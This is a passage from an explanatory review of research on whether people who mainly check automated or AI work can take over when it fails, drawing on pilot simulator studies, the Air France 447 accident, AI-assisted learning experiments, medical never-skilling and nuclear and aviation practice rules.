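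A follow-up with 24 pilots compared obvious failures with subtle ones. Gawron gives the range of times before pilots recognised or first responded to each:

| Failure | Fastest pilot | Slowest pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft rapidly | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Trim runs toward nose-down | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Nose drifts at 0.2 degrees a second | 0.3 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
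| Attitude indicator slowly goes wrong | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

The 0.3-second response was probably a coincidence, since the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree. The other figures reflect two different problems. People notice a sudden failure at once but have little time to deal with it, whereas they may have minutes to deal with a slow one but not realize that anything is wrong. Practice at checking should help more with slow failures, because the hard part is noticing a small discrepancy.

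Noticing a failure may not be enough to recover from it, however. Beringer and Harris describe the pilot of a light aircraft who told air traffic control that he couldn't turn off the autopilot. He struggled with the controls for 45 minutes and crashed while approaching Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim fully nose-down, so he had needed to pull with about 45 pounds of force to stay level. He had probably managed to disconnect the autopilot but had not found or fixed the trim problem. Pilots can create the same difficulty by overpowering a working autopilot, which is the natural response to an unwanted movement, because many autopilots trim the aircraft against the pilot after a few seconds.

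The simulator times are only a rough guide to real flights. Pilots might have reacted sooner in a real aircraft, where they could have felt a sudden roll, because the simulator did not move. But they met four failures in little more than an hour, so they must have been on their guard by the last. Woods, who co-wrote the 1997 chapter, thinks a response that takes five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in reality, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*.

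### Familiar emergencies at unfamiliar moments

People can also fail at an emergency they have practised many times. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies from their regular training, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as in training. But according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

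These pilots knew the correct responses, since they had just produced them, but they may still have lacked a skill. Geven argues that recognising an emergency in its many possible forms is itself a skill, which standard drills don't teach. If so, some of what looks like the effect of surprise is a lack of practice at diagnosis. A checker who has seen thousands of varied errors might have an advantage here, if those errors resemble the signs of a real failure.

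In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised. They ran a more controlled experiment, testing twenty airline pilots on a single kind of emergency, an aerodynamic stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. After a briefing and some practice, each pilot met the same stall twice. In one test, the pilots knew the stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed they had moved on to an experiment about sensory illusions, and the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

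When the 20 pilots expected the stall, 16 began by lowering the nose without making large rudder or roll inputs at the same time. Only 6 did so when it surprised them. The number who disconnected the automatic throttle early enough fell from 11 to 6, and the number who used the trim to help fell from 9 to 3. No pilot met more of the researchers' four criteria when surprised than when prepared. Pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond when surprised, compared with 2.0 when prepared, although some of that delay must have come from looking away to answer the question.

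Surprise made their responses less orderly, but all twenty recovered safely. Several had also failed to meet the criteria when they knew what was coming. Landman and colleagues lacked the means and qualifications to train them to full proficiency, and acknowledge that such proficiency might have protected them. Surprise and lack of skill may therefore compound each other. Anderson's theory predicts that a trainee who has only practised verification will have to work out a remedy from facts. Surprise would probably affect that trainee more than someone whose response is automatic.

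Surprise differs from *startle*, the body's rapid reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud bang can startle someone who expects it, and a slow change in an instrument can surprise someone without startling them. Landman and colleagues suggest that a surprised person has to make an effort to replace one understanding of the situation with another before choosing what to do. Startle adds acute stress, which can disrupt thinking and control of movement. In their experiment, surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10 and startle ratings from 1.2 to 4.3, so the results mainly concern surprise.

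*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that startle and surprise have different effects. In the study, 26 pilots flew eight short simulated flights, with events such as a lightning strike or shifting cargo, while classifying spoken numbers as odd or even. Pilots who reported stronger startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect. Perhaps surprise leads people to think about the wrong problem more than it slows their thinking, and a test with numbers would miss that kind of mistake.

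Surprise also seems to be more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* cites a count of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 reports mentioned surprise and 134 mentioned startle. Such reports are voluntary, so they show the proportions better than the true frequency. For an on-call engineer, too, a misleading graph is probably more dangerous than the noise of the alarm.

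### Losing track of the system

Even a skilled person who expects a failure can take over badly if they don't know the system's current state. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. An operator can have this problem despite a good internal model of the system. For example, they may know that closing a valve raises the pressure, but not that somebody closed that valve ten minutes ago.

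*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the experiment in which people made slower decisions after losing a computer's help. They chose routes for a car, some unaided and others with help that ranged from advice to full automation. Endsley and Kiris also asked them questions to measure how well they were following the situation. People with more automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who worked by hand, but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant for the task. Those with the poorest grasp were also the slowest after the failure.

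Skill loss through disuse is an unlikely explanation because the experiment was so short. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out. The result suggests that somebody can look at every relevant display and still lack awareness of the situation. A supervisor who only asked whether the person had read the displays would miss the problem.

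Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work. They say people doing this work can fail because they don't know the state of the system, don't know which action would stabilise it, or have forgotten how to carry out the action by hand. A code reviewer also accepts and rejects a computer's actions, but need not do so passively. Manzey's students opened nearly all the gauges they needed before accepting the machine's diagnosis, and could still diagnose faults well when the aid was gone.

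An engineer woken by an alarm at night is out of the loop however she was trained, because she wasn't watching the service. She first has to find out what changed, what has failed and what her colleagues have already tried, though years of production work would probably make her faster. Knowledge of the work helps people interpret what they see, so a beginner may understand less from the same screen. If a trainee who has only checked automated work loses track of a failure, the underlying problem may still be something that checking didn't teach.

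### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilot-training company CAE uses the accident in its *Human Performance Guide* (2023) to illustrate the dangers of startle. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, supports a more complicated explanation.

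The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots mainly needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings returned about a minute later. The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

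| Time after disconnection | What happened | Part of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | A co-pilot said that he had the controls | Detection succeeded |
| The next few seconds | He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began climbing toward 38,000 feet | Correction went wrong before any diagnosis |
| About 10 seconds | The co-pilots said that they had lost reliable speed readings, but did not call for the procedure for this failure | Diagnosis was partly right; correction was missing |
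| 46 seconds | A stall warning began and continued for almost a minute, but neither co-pilot referred to it | The pilots may not have registered the warning; they did not diagnose the stall |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returned as the aircraft fell; soon afterwards the warning stopped | Diagnosis failed |
| The remaining time | The co-pilot flying mostly kept the nose up, with only brief attempts to lower it | Correction failed |

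The automation made diagnosis harder. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings needed for the stall warning as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose and the measured speed rose, the warning returned. A pilot who did not know this could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, also disappeared and reappeared several times, and the BEA thought it might have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up.

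There is good evidence that the co-pilots lacked skill. The BEA found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. In the first half-minute, the co-pilot who was flying also made repeated large corrections from side to side, much as Bainbridge's inexperienced operators overshot and corrected. But nobody had tested him in these conditions before, so there is no way to know how well he would have flown with a warning. The BEA also reviewed thirteen earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost their airspeed readings. None ended in a crash, though there was little sign that those crews had followed the official procedure either. So the lack of training may have made the accident possible without being enough to cause it.

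The co-pilots seem to have been following the flight when the autopilot disconnected. About two minutes earlier, they had been discussing the weather and had changed course to avoid some of it. Afterwards they lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and when the captain returned, one told him that they had lost control and did not understand anything. The cockpit had no camera, so the recordings don't show what either of them was looking at. The flight recorder also did not store the airspeed displayed to the co-pilot who was flying, so investigators can't say how much he overlooked and how much his instruments misled him.

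The BEA thought startle and surprise helped to explain the first excessive movements of the controls. That is plausible, since most of Landman's pilots responded poorly to a surprising stall even though they had practised stalls shortly before. But the BEA could only infer the pilots' state from what they said and did. Startle also seems to explain the first few seconds better than the next four minutes. A mistaken idea of what was happening could have lasted much longer, especially since the warning stopped and started at misleading moments.

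The BEA's findings point more to a manual flying skill that the co-pilots had never practised in these conditions than to one that had faded, although people often cite the accident as evidence that automation erodes such skill. The findings don't show what checking alone would have taught, because all three pilots had learned to fly by hand.

The same caution applies to anyone who takes over badly after years of checking. If the junior engineer flounders in her first outage, she may never have learned how to repair a live service. Or she may have learned a good deal from reviewing but been unable to use it, because the service behaved in a way nobody expected and she knew nothing about its current state. An experienced engineer with the same alarm and the same misleading graphs might have done no better. The junior engineer's failure would count against checking only if people who had learned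 by doing the work coped better with no more warning or information than she had. Success in an announced drill wouldn't prove that she was ready either, since Casner's eighteen pilots all did well when the emergencies came as they had practised them.

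## Can people learn to do a task by watching or reviewing it?

People can learn a good deal by watching. In several experiments, people who watched someone else do a task, or who read a finished example, later did it about as well as those who had practised it. This is the best evidence that two years of reviewing might prepare the junior engineer for her outage. Studies of people learning with AI are less encouraging on average, but most of those learners used AI to complete a task, and few were asked to judge its work.

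### Watching somebody else run a system

Osman (2008), in *Seeing is as Good as Doing*, had 96 people learn to control a complex system that changed over time. Some acted on the system and others only observed it. In both groups, some people described the changes they saw as if-then rules, like "if this input goes up, that output goes down". These people controlled the system better than the rest, knew more about how it behaved and had more insight into their own performance. When instructions encouraged them to look for rules, observers reached a high standard, as did people who had acted on the system.

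In the "leaky cans" experiment of 1975, by contrast, people who had watched an automatic controller coped only while the plant behaved as usual. Osman's observers must have seen more variety, or they could not have worked out the rules. Describing the changes in words probably helped too, since it gave them facts they could use both to predict results and to choose actions.

This result is not strong enough to conclude that watching and acting are equally good. If the 96 people were split evenly between the two roles, a comparison of that size would fail to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation about one time in three.

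Burns and Vollmeyer showed in 2002 that people solve problems more accurately if they learn about a system without a specific goal. In *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving*, Osman found the same effect whether people learned by acting or by observing, and observers did as well as those who acted when the instructions did not push them toward a specific goal. A reviewer usually has a specific goal, which is to decide whether one output meets its requirements. If the finding carries over, an engineer who reads a code change only to approve or reject it will learn less about the service than one who reads the same lines to find out how the service works.

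When medical schools simulate an emergency, only a few students can treat the patient, so the rest of the class watches. In 2019 Delisle and colleagues pooled 13 randomised trials that compared the two roles, with 426 active participants and 374 observers. The active participants learned more, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means the typical active participant would outscore about 58% of the observers. Only one trial measured how people behaved afterwards, and it found no significant difference. None measured what happened to patients.

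In nursing education, people who watch a simulation learn the same as those who take part, according to *Simulation Observers Learn the Same as Participants* (Johnson, 2019). Debriefing may be part of the reason, because it lets observers review the decisions with the people who made them.

Observers of a simulated emergency watch people puzzle over symptoms, try a remedy and find out whether it worked, which most checkers never see. The junior engineer has mostly read changes to a service that was working normally. The medical trials therefore suggest that she could learn a lot by sitting beside a colleague during an outage, but they are weaker evidence that she could learn the same things from reviewing changes.

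### Learning from a finished example

Some of the largest experiments on this question used cover letters. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked people to rewrite badly written letters. Everyone began by rewriting one letter and taking a short lesson in five principles of clear writing, such as "less is more". In one experiment, with 2,003 people, one group then practised on another letter on their own, a second practised with an AI tool that applied the five principles, and a third only looked at the AI's version, which they could not edit. For the final test, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, and they could not copy and paste.

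People who had only seen the example wrote better letters than people who had practised alone, by 0.37 of a standard deviation. They did as well as people who had practised with the tool, although they had typed nothing and had spent about three minutes less than those who practised alone. A day later, their advantage over the solo group was nearly as large (0.32). When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they picked applicants from the example group 52% of the time and from the solo group 47% of the time.

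The final test required people to write a letter, so what they learned by reading carried over to writing. Most people don't expect this result. When Lira and colleagues described an earlier version of the experiment to 150 people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

Practising alone was a weak comparison, though. In the earlier experiment, with 2,238 people, those who practised alone did no better the next day than those who didn't practise. Rewriting a single letter with hardly any feedback is one of the least instructive ways to practise doing a task. Lira and colleagues therefore ran a tougher comparison, with 2,997 people, some of whom got a rewrite and comments from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. People who had practised with AI still scored 0.20 of a standard deviation higher than this group, but readers were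 equally likely to choose applicants from either group for interview.

The scoring may explain some of that discrepancy. An AI model rated each letter on the five principles that the tool applied, so anyone who had picked up the tool's style would score well. But the model's ratings agreed with human ratings about as closely as two human raters agreed with each other.

People in the example group read the AI's letter without having to judge its quality, so they were not verifying it. They were also not beginners, since about three-quarters had college degrees and all had rewritten a letter by hand a few minutes earlier.

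A cover letter is also an unusually good example to learn from, because everything that makes it effective is on the page. Lira and colleagues doubt that examples would help as much in mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. The result of a repair during an outage shows even less. The Amazon engineers' first repair restored a set of addresses, and reading those addresses wouldn't teach anyone how to discover that they were missing.

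### Reading code and writing code

Studies of programming test more directly whether judging a piece of work prepares people to produce one. In 1987, McKendree and Anderson found little transfer between evaluating LISP expressions, which means working out what they return, and writing them. Pennington and colleagues later found more transfer than Anderson's theory allows.

A small example shows how both results are possible. In LISP, `car` returns the first item of a list and `cdr` returns everything after it. Somebody reading `(car (cdr '(a b c)))` can work from the inside out, seeing that `cdr` returns the list `(b c)` and `car` then returns `b`. Somebody writing code from scratch to get the second item must realise that removing the first item puts the second one at the front. Reading the code doesn't require choosing the steps, so getting faster at it need not help with writing.

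But a reader who asks what the expression achieves may notice that "the first item of the rest" always means "the second item", which is as useful for writing expressions as for reading them. Pennington and colleagues thought this kind of knowledge explained the extra transfer.

Anderson and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that practising in one direction helps more with that direction than with the reverse, so their results differ only in how much it helps with the reverse. An experienced reviewer may therefore be much quicker at reviewing than at writing without having become any worse at writing.

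In both experiments, people practised reading code themselves, so these studies are closer to verification than most of the AI research is. However, nobody had to repair a running program. General lessons are the most likely to carry over to an outage. A reviewer who finds a bug like Amazon's might remember only that this program needed a second check. If she instead concluded that any check can be out of date by the time a program acts on it, she would have something to look for when an unfamiliar system fails.

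### Learning a programming library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when AI can write programmers' code for them. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

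The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, and chance would rarely produce one that large (p = 0.01). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find errors in code and explain them, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin point out that both groups had read plenty of code, but the programmers without AI had met more errors (a median of three each, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them. Some errors, such as passing a function the wrong kind of object, came from misunderstanding the library, and people had to grasp the idea behind the error before they could continue.

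This result is a concern for verification as well as intervention, because both involve finding errors. It needs to be replicated, though, since Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to break the results down by type of question.

The AI users were not training as checkers. Their instructions were to finish quickly, and they could use the assistant however they liked. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using it:

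| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the writing to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
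| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The lowest scores came from people who had the AI both check and repair the code. The two people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it came closest to being reviewers, and they had the highest average score. Two people are too few to prove anything, and more curious or capable programmers may have chosen the better methods. Even so, their scores suggest that people can learn from code somebody else has written.

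Typing alone seems to teach people very little. The nine people who copied out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted it. If people learn more by doing a task than by watching or reviewing it, the benefit must come from making decisions and dealing with the consequences.

The quiz did not require writing code, and participants never had to restore a failed system, so the study measured some of the knowledge needed to diagnose a failure and none of the skill needed to correct one. The study also lasted about an hour. Its assistant was a chatbot that waited for questions, whereas today's coding agents write and run programs by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect people to do even less of the thinking when they use agents.

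### Who does the thinking?

Other experiments support the same explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials that tested people after taking the AI away. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand secondary-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. It raised their practice scores by 48%, but they later scored 17% lower in an exam than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students who had never had the chatbot.

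Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 of a standard deviation. The harm was mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But Contractor and Reyes found that, among 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 of a standard deviation. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

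In a study by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy while an AI system evaluated their attempts and guided them. This is the opposite of verification-only training, in which people check a machine's work. Participants improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures, but empathy is too different from programming or mathematics for a comparison of effect sizes to mean much.

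Fan regards the idea that people learn when they do the thinking, and don't when the machine does it, as a strong candidate but not an established result. The researchers randomly assigned whether people had an assistant, or which type of assistant or feedback they got, but not how much of the thinking they did. They therefore could not compare people trained only to check with people trained only to produce. People who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

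Self-selection is a bigger problem outside controlled trials. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to want help, so the help may not have caused the difference. The figures do support the claim that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do alone.

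*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody can see which of them used AI, so the paper relies on indirect signs: more solutions accepted at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. According to Fan's summary, programmers who showed these signs gained less skill if they seemed to be using AI in place of practice, but not if they seemed to be using it alongside practice. However, a programmer who had become more careful would show the same signs. If the signs do indicate AI use, then AI users were getting less practice at working out why a program had failed and trying again.

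### What people do when they check AI output

Few studies look closely at learners as they check work. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) collected journals from 145 first-year software engineering students. The students had to assess each AI response they used in their coursework and describe anything they did about its flaws. They recorded 962 exchanges and reported stepping in 172 times, which meant dealing with an unsatisfactory answer, not taking over a failed system.

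Outright errors accounted for only 16.9% of these cases. In 74.4%, the students objected that the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too general or too complicated. People need some idea of what a good solution would look like to judge whether an output suits a task, so this kind of checking may exercise more of the knowledge needed to produce one than looking for errors does.

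The students also did more than judge the AI's output. Where Shakiba and Chaffey could tell what a student had done, the student had changed the output directly 51% of the time and rewritten the instructions to the AI 28% of the time. Reviewing can therefore include a fair amount of production work. A company that wanted its reviewers to learn might encourage them to make such corrections themselves instead of sending everything back to the machine.

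The journals record only the problems students noticed, and the students assessed their own work. They were less confident in their judgement when they thought an output had minor flaws than when they thought it was perfect. This could mean that they were sensibly cautious about doubtful cases, or that they were too easily satisfied by fluent outputs. To find out, somebody would have to check the outputs the students rated perfect.

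Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, uses university mathematics to illustrate a more basic difficulty. Some checks are easy but limited. For example, a student can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, without knowing how it was found. Other checks, such as judging whether a mathematical model rests on sensible assumptions, require nearly as much competence as doing the work.

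When training consists only of checking work, the checks a beginner can manage may teach little about producing it, and the most instructive ones may be too hard for someone who has never done the work. Teachers might solve this by gradually making the checks harder, but that would require more than giving beginners a queue of outputs to review.

Pocket calculators are the obvious counterexample, because schools handed arithmetic over to them without the general collapse in numeracy that people feared. Osano replies that students learned the basics first, and that calculators could do only a narrow part of mathematics, so students still had to do the rest. Generative AI offers plausible answers at every level, so students no longer have to do any part themselves. Osano advises students to construct their own answers before they delegate work to AI, but admits that nobody knows whether people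 must learn in this order or have just always been taught that way.

### Never-skilling in medicine and software

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the system before and after the clinics adopted it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% afterwards.

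A fall of about a fifth would matter a great deal to patients, but the study's design can't show that AI caused it. The doctors examined different patients before and after, and other changes in the clinics during those months, such as in workload, could have contributed. A comparison with similar doctors who had never used AI would have made the result much more convincing.

If AI was the cause, the result shows deskilling, because these doctors had already learned to find adenomas without help. When they used AI, they still performed the examinations themselves while it helped them look, so they were not merely checking its conclusions. Real patients depended on their unaided skill, but none of the doctors had to recover after the system suddenly failed.

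Cottingham contrasts this study with another in which radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. The residents were still in training, so their improvement is evidence against the fear that AI always prevents learning. Neither study trained people only to verify automated work, and Laurah Turner, who directs work on AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that the two are not really comparable because they involved different specialties, designs and groups of people.

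The 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on never-skilling argues that it could happen to such trainees, but does not measure whether it has. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper from September 2026, traces the idea to Berzin and Topol and credits Ke and colleagues with developing it for medical education. Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner can become useless or even distracting once the person has learned to organise the subject. By itself, this effect is a reason to give beginners more help, so the case for never-skilling also depends on the claim that AI often does the beginner's reasoning instead of guiding it.

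Experience may not fully protect a doctor either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with decades of practice may know little about one unusual condition, and is then in much the same position as a trainee. The paper also describes a third danger, *mis-skilling*, in which people come to accept the AI's errors as correct. This could be a particular problem for trainees who have only ever checked the AI's work, because they may have learned what normal results look like largely from the AI. People who have done the work themselves have another source of that knowledge.

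In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) describe a hypothetical trainee surgeon whose AI system classifies a complicated fracture and recommends how to fix it before the trainee has studied the images. They warn that such a trainee may become "highly proficient at verifying an answer without learning how to generate one." Their editorial offers no measurements of trainees like this, and the evidence they cite on loss of skill comes mostly from doctors who had already qualified. They recommend that trainees reach their own conclusion before comparing it with the AI's.

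*AI In Dental Education*, a commentary published in September 2026, reserves the term "never-skilled" for people who get through their training without learning to reason independently, because AI has repeatedly done the reasoning for them. A student can be excellent at using AI and still fit the definition. The commentary attributes the problem more to the training programme than to the student, because the programme lets people advance without showing what they can do alone.

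Some of the evidence on never-skilling in software comes from engineers' accounts of their own careers. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight students and recent graduates and six senior engineers in South Korea. They found participants through personal and professional contacts and did not test anyone's skills, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is or whether the juniors would cope with an outage. According to the interviews, senior engineers used to give small bug fixes and routine programming to juniors, but now do much of this work themselves with AI. The seniors, who learned to program by hand, then review the AI's code, and juniors miss practice in both writing and checking code.

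## What practice do safety rules require, and could simulators replace hands-on work?

Regulators of nuclear power stations and airlines have long had to decide how much practice people need when their job is mostly to monitor machines. Their rules show where regulators accept watching or directing as practice and where they require people to work the controls themselves, though the rules don't measure what monitoring teaches.

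### What counts as practice?

*Operators' Licenses*, in the U.S. government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators at American power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers, before resuming normal duties.

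The rule counts hours spent in a position that requires a licence, as long as the person carries out the duties and is responsible for them. An operator can therefore meet the requirement without moving a control, by spending every shift watching a reactor run steadily at full power. Such shifts keep people familiar with the plant and its current state, which should make them less likely to be out of the loop when something fails, but they offer very little practice at correcting a fault.

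To get their first licence, applicants must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (which determines whether the nuclear reaction speeds up or slows down), either at the plant or on a simulator that closely reproduces it. People who apply directly for a senior operator's licence, which allows them to direct others, without having worked as an operator must also make the five changes themselves. Supervising somebody else does not count, according to *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), in which staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answer the industry's questions. A change on the real plant can be fairly small, but its effect must be clearly visible so that the applicant gets feedback. This requirement is close to Bainbridge's view of how people come to understand a process.

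eCFR lists 27 manoeuvres and faults for licensed operators' refresher training, twelve to practise every year and the rest every two years. They include a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power and a malfunction of an automatic control system. Ordinary operators must work the controls, whereas senior operators can also get credit for directing the people who do. Plants may instead use a refresher programme of their own design if the NRC approves it.

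This difference makes sense if building a skill takes more than keeping it. Directing is also more demanding than most checking, because the person giving the orders has to choose the next action instead of judging one a machine has already chosen. So the rule is a poor precedent for treating code review as practice at repairing a service.

Operators also take an operating test every year, in which they carry out a sample of normal and emergency tasks. Tests can be more than a year apart, though. NRC staff would accept one in December 2023 and the next in June 2025, because the two fall in different years of the same training cycle.

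Newer American rules rely less on fixed numbers. The NRC finalised separate rules for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant proposes its own way of keeping operators proficient, which the NRC must approve, and there is no set number of shifts. For advanced plants that should be able to handle accidents without help from their operators, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* lets operators use simulators to stay proficient, though trainees must still work the controls of the plant or a simulator. The older rules may change too. The NRC expected to publish a proposed revision in April 2026, according to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), but the shift requirement was still in the regulations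 in July.

A plant that designs its own programme could replace hours of watching with more useful practice. But if Gan and Gan's economic model is right, organisations tend to cut practice as their automation improves, so much depends on what the NRC will approve.

Airline pilots have to meet a much smaller minimum. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, all of which can be done in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Relief pilots on international routes routinely use a simulator to get their landings up to date, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. The rule for some smaller commercial operators, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*,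 requires the captain to have made the take-offs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls", wording that the airline rule doesn't include.

The required three landings in 90 days are probably too few to keep manual flying precise. The long-haul captains studied by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar landed about three times as often as the rule requires, yet long-haul pilots still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The rule also has pilots practice manual flying, the skill they seem to keep best. The veteran pilots in Casner's study had more trouble keeping track of the flight, and landing practice does little to prevent that.

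The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers but sets no minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan's summary, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article covers how overseers can stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to establish that they could manage without it.

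The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, so organisations need to check which date now applies.

| Person | Required practice | Does watching or directing count? | Does a simulator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant for a reactor licence | Five significant changes to power or reactivity | No | Yes |
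| Licensed reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Yes, in a responsible position on shift | No |
| Senior reactor operator in refresher training | A list of manoeuvres and faults, or an approved alternative | Directing counts | Yes |
| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | No | Yes |
| Overseer of a high-risk AI system in the EU | No set amount | Not specified | Not specified |

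### Can people rehearse failures instead of doing the work?

Hands-on production work also prepares people imperfectly for failures, because failures are rare. An engineer could write code by hand for two years and see only a few outages, and an operator could run a plant for a decade without losing its coolant. A simulator can produce both kinds of failure in an afternoon. On this view, an employer could let the machine do the production work and have people check it, as long as they regularly rehearse failures in a simulator.

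Gan and Gan argue that an organisation need not preserve every task through which people used to learn, because simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises might replace some of them. They cite McGaghie and colleagues (2011), who found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Deliberate practice means repeating a well-defined task, with feedback, to improve particular parts of it.

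That is good evidence for rehearsal, but not for learning by checking. Medical trainees in a simulator carry out the procedure themselves, on a model instead of a patient. McGaghie and colleagues compared two kinds of hands-on training, and people didn't learn mainly by judging a machine's work in either one. Gan and Gan also point out that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. A trainee who practises inserting a catheter fifty times may become very good at it without learning which patients need one.

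Trainees can also practise with automation that fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

This kind of training seems worthwhile for anyone who checks automated work, but it mainly improved verification. It gave people a reason to look more closely at the machine's answer, which doesn't help when the machine produces no answer. Even for checking, it may not be enough. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

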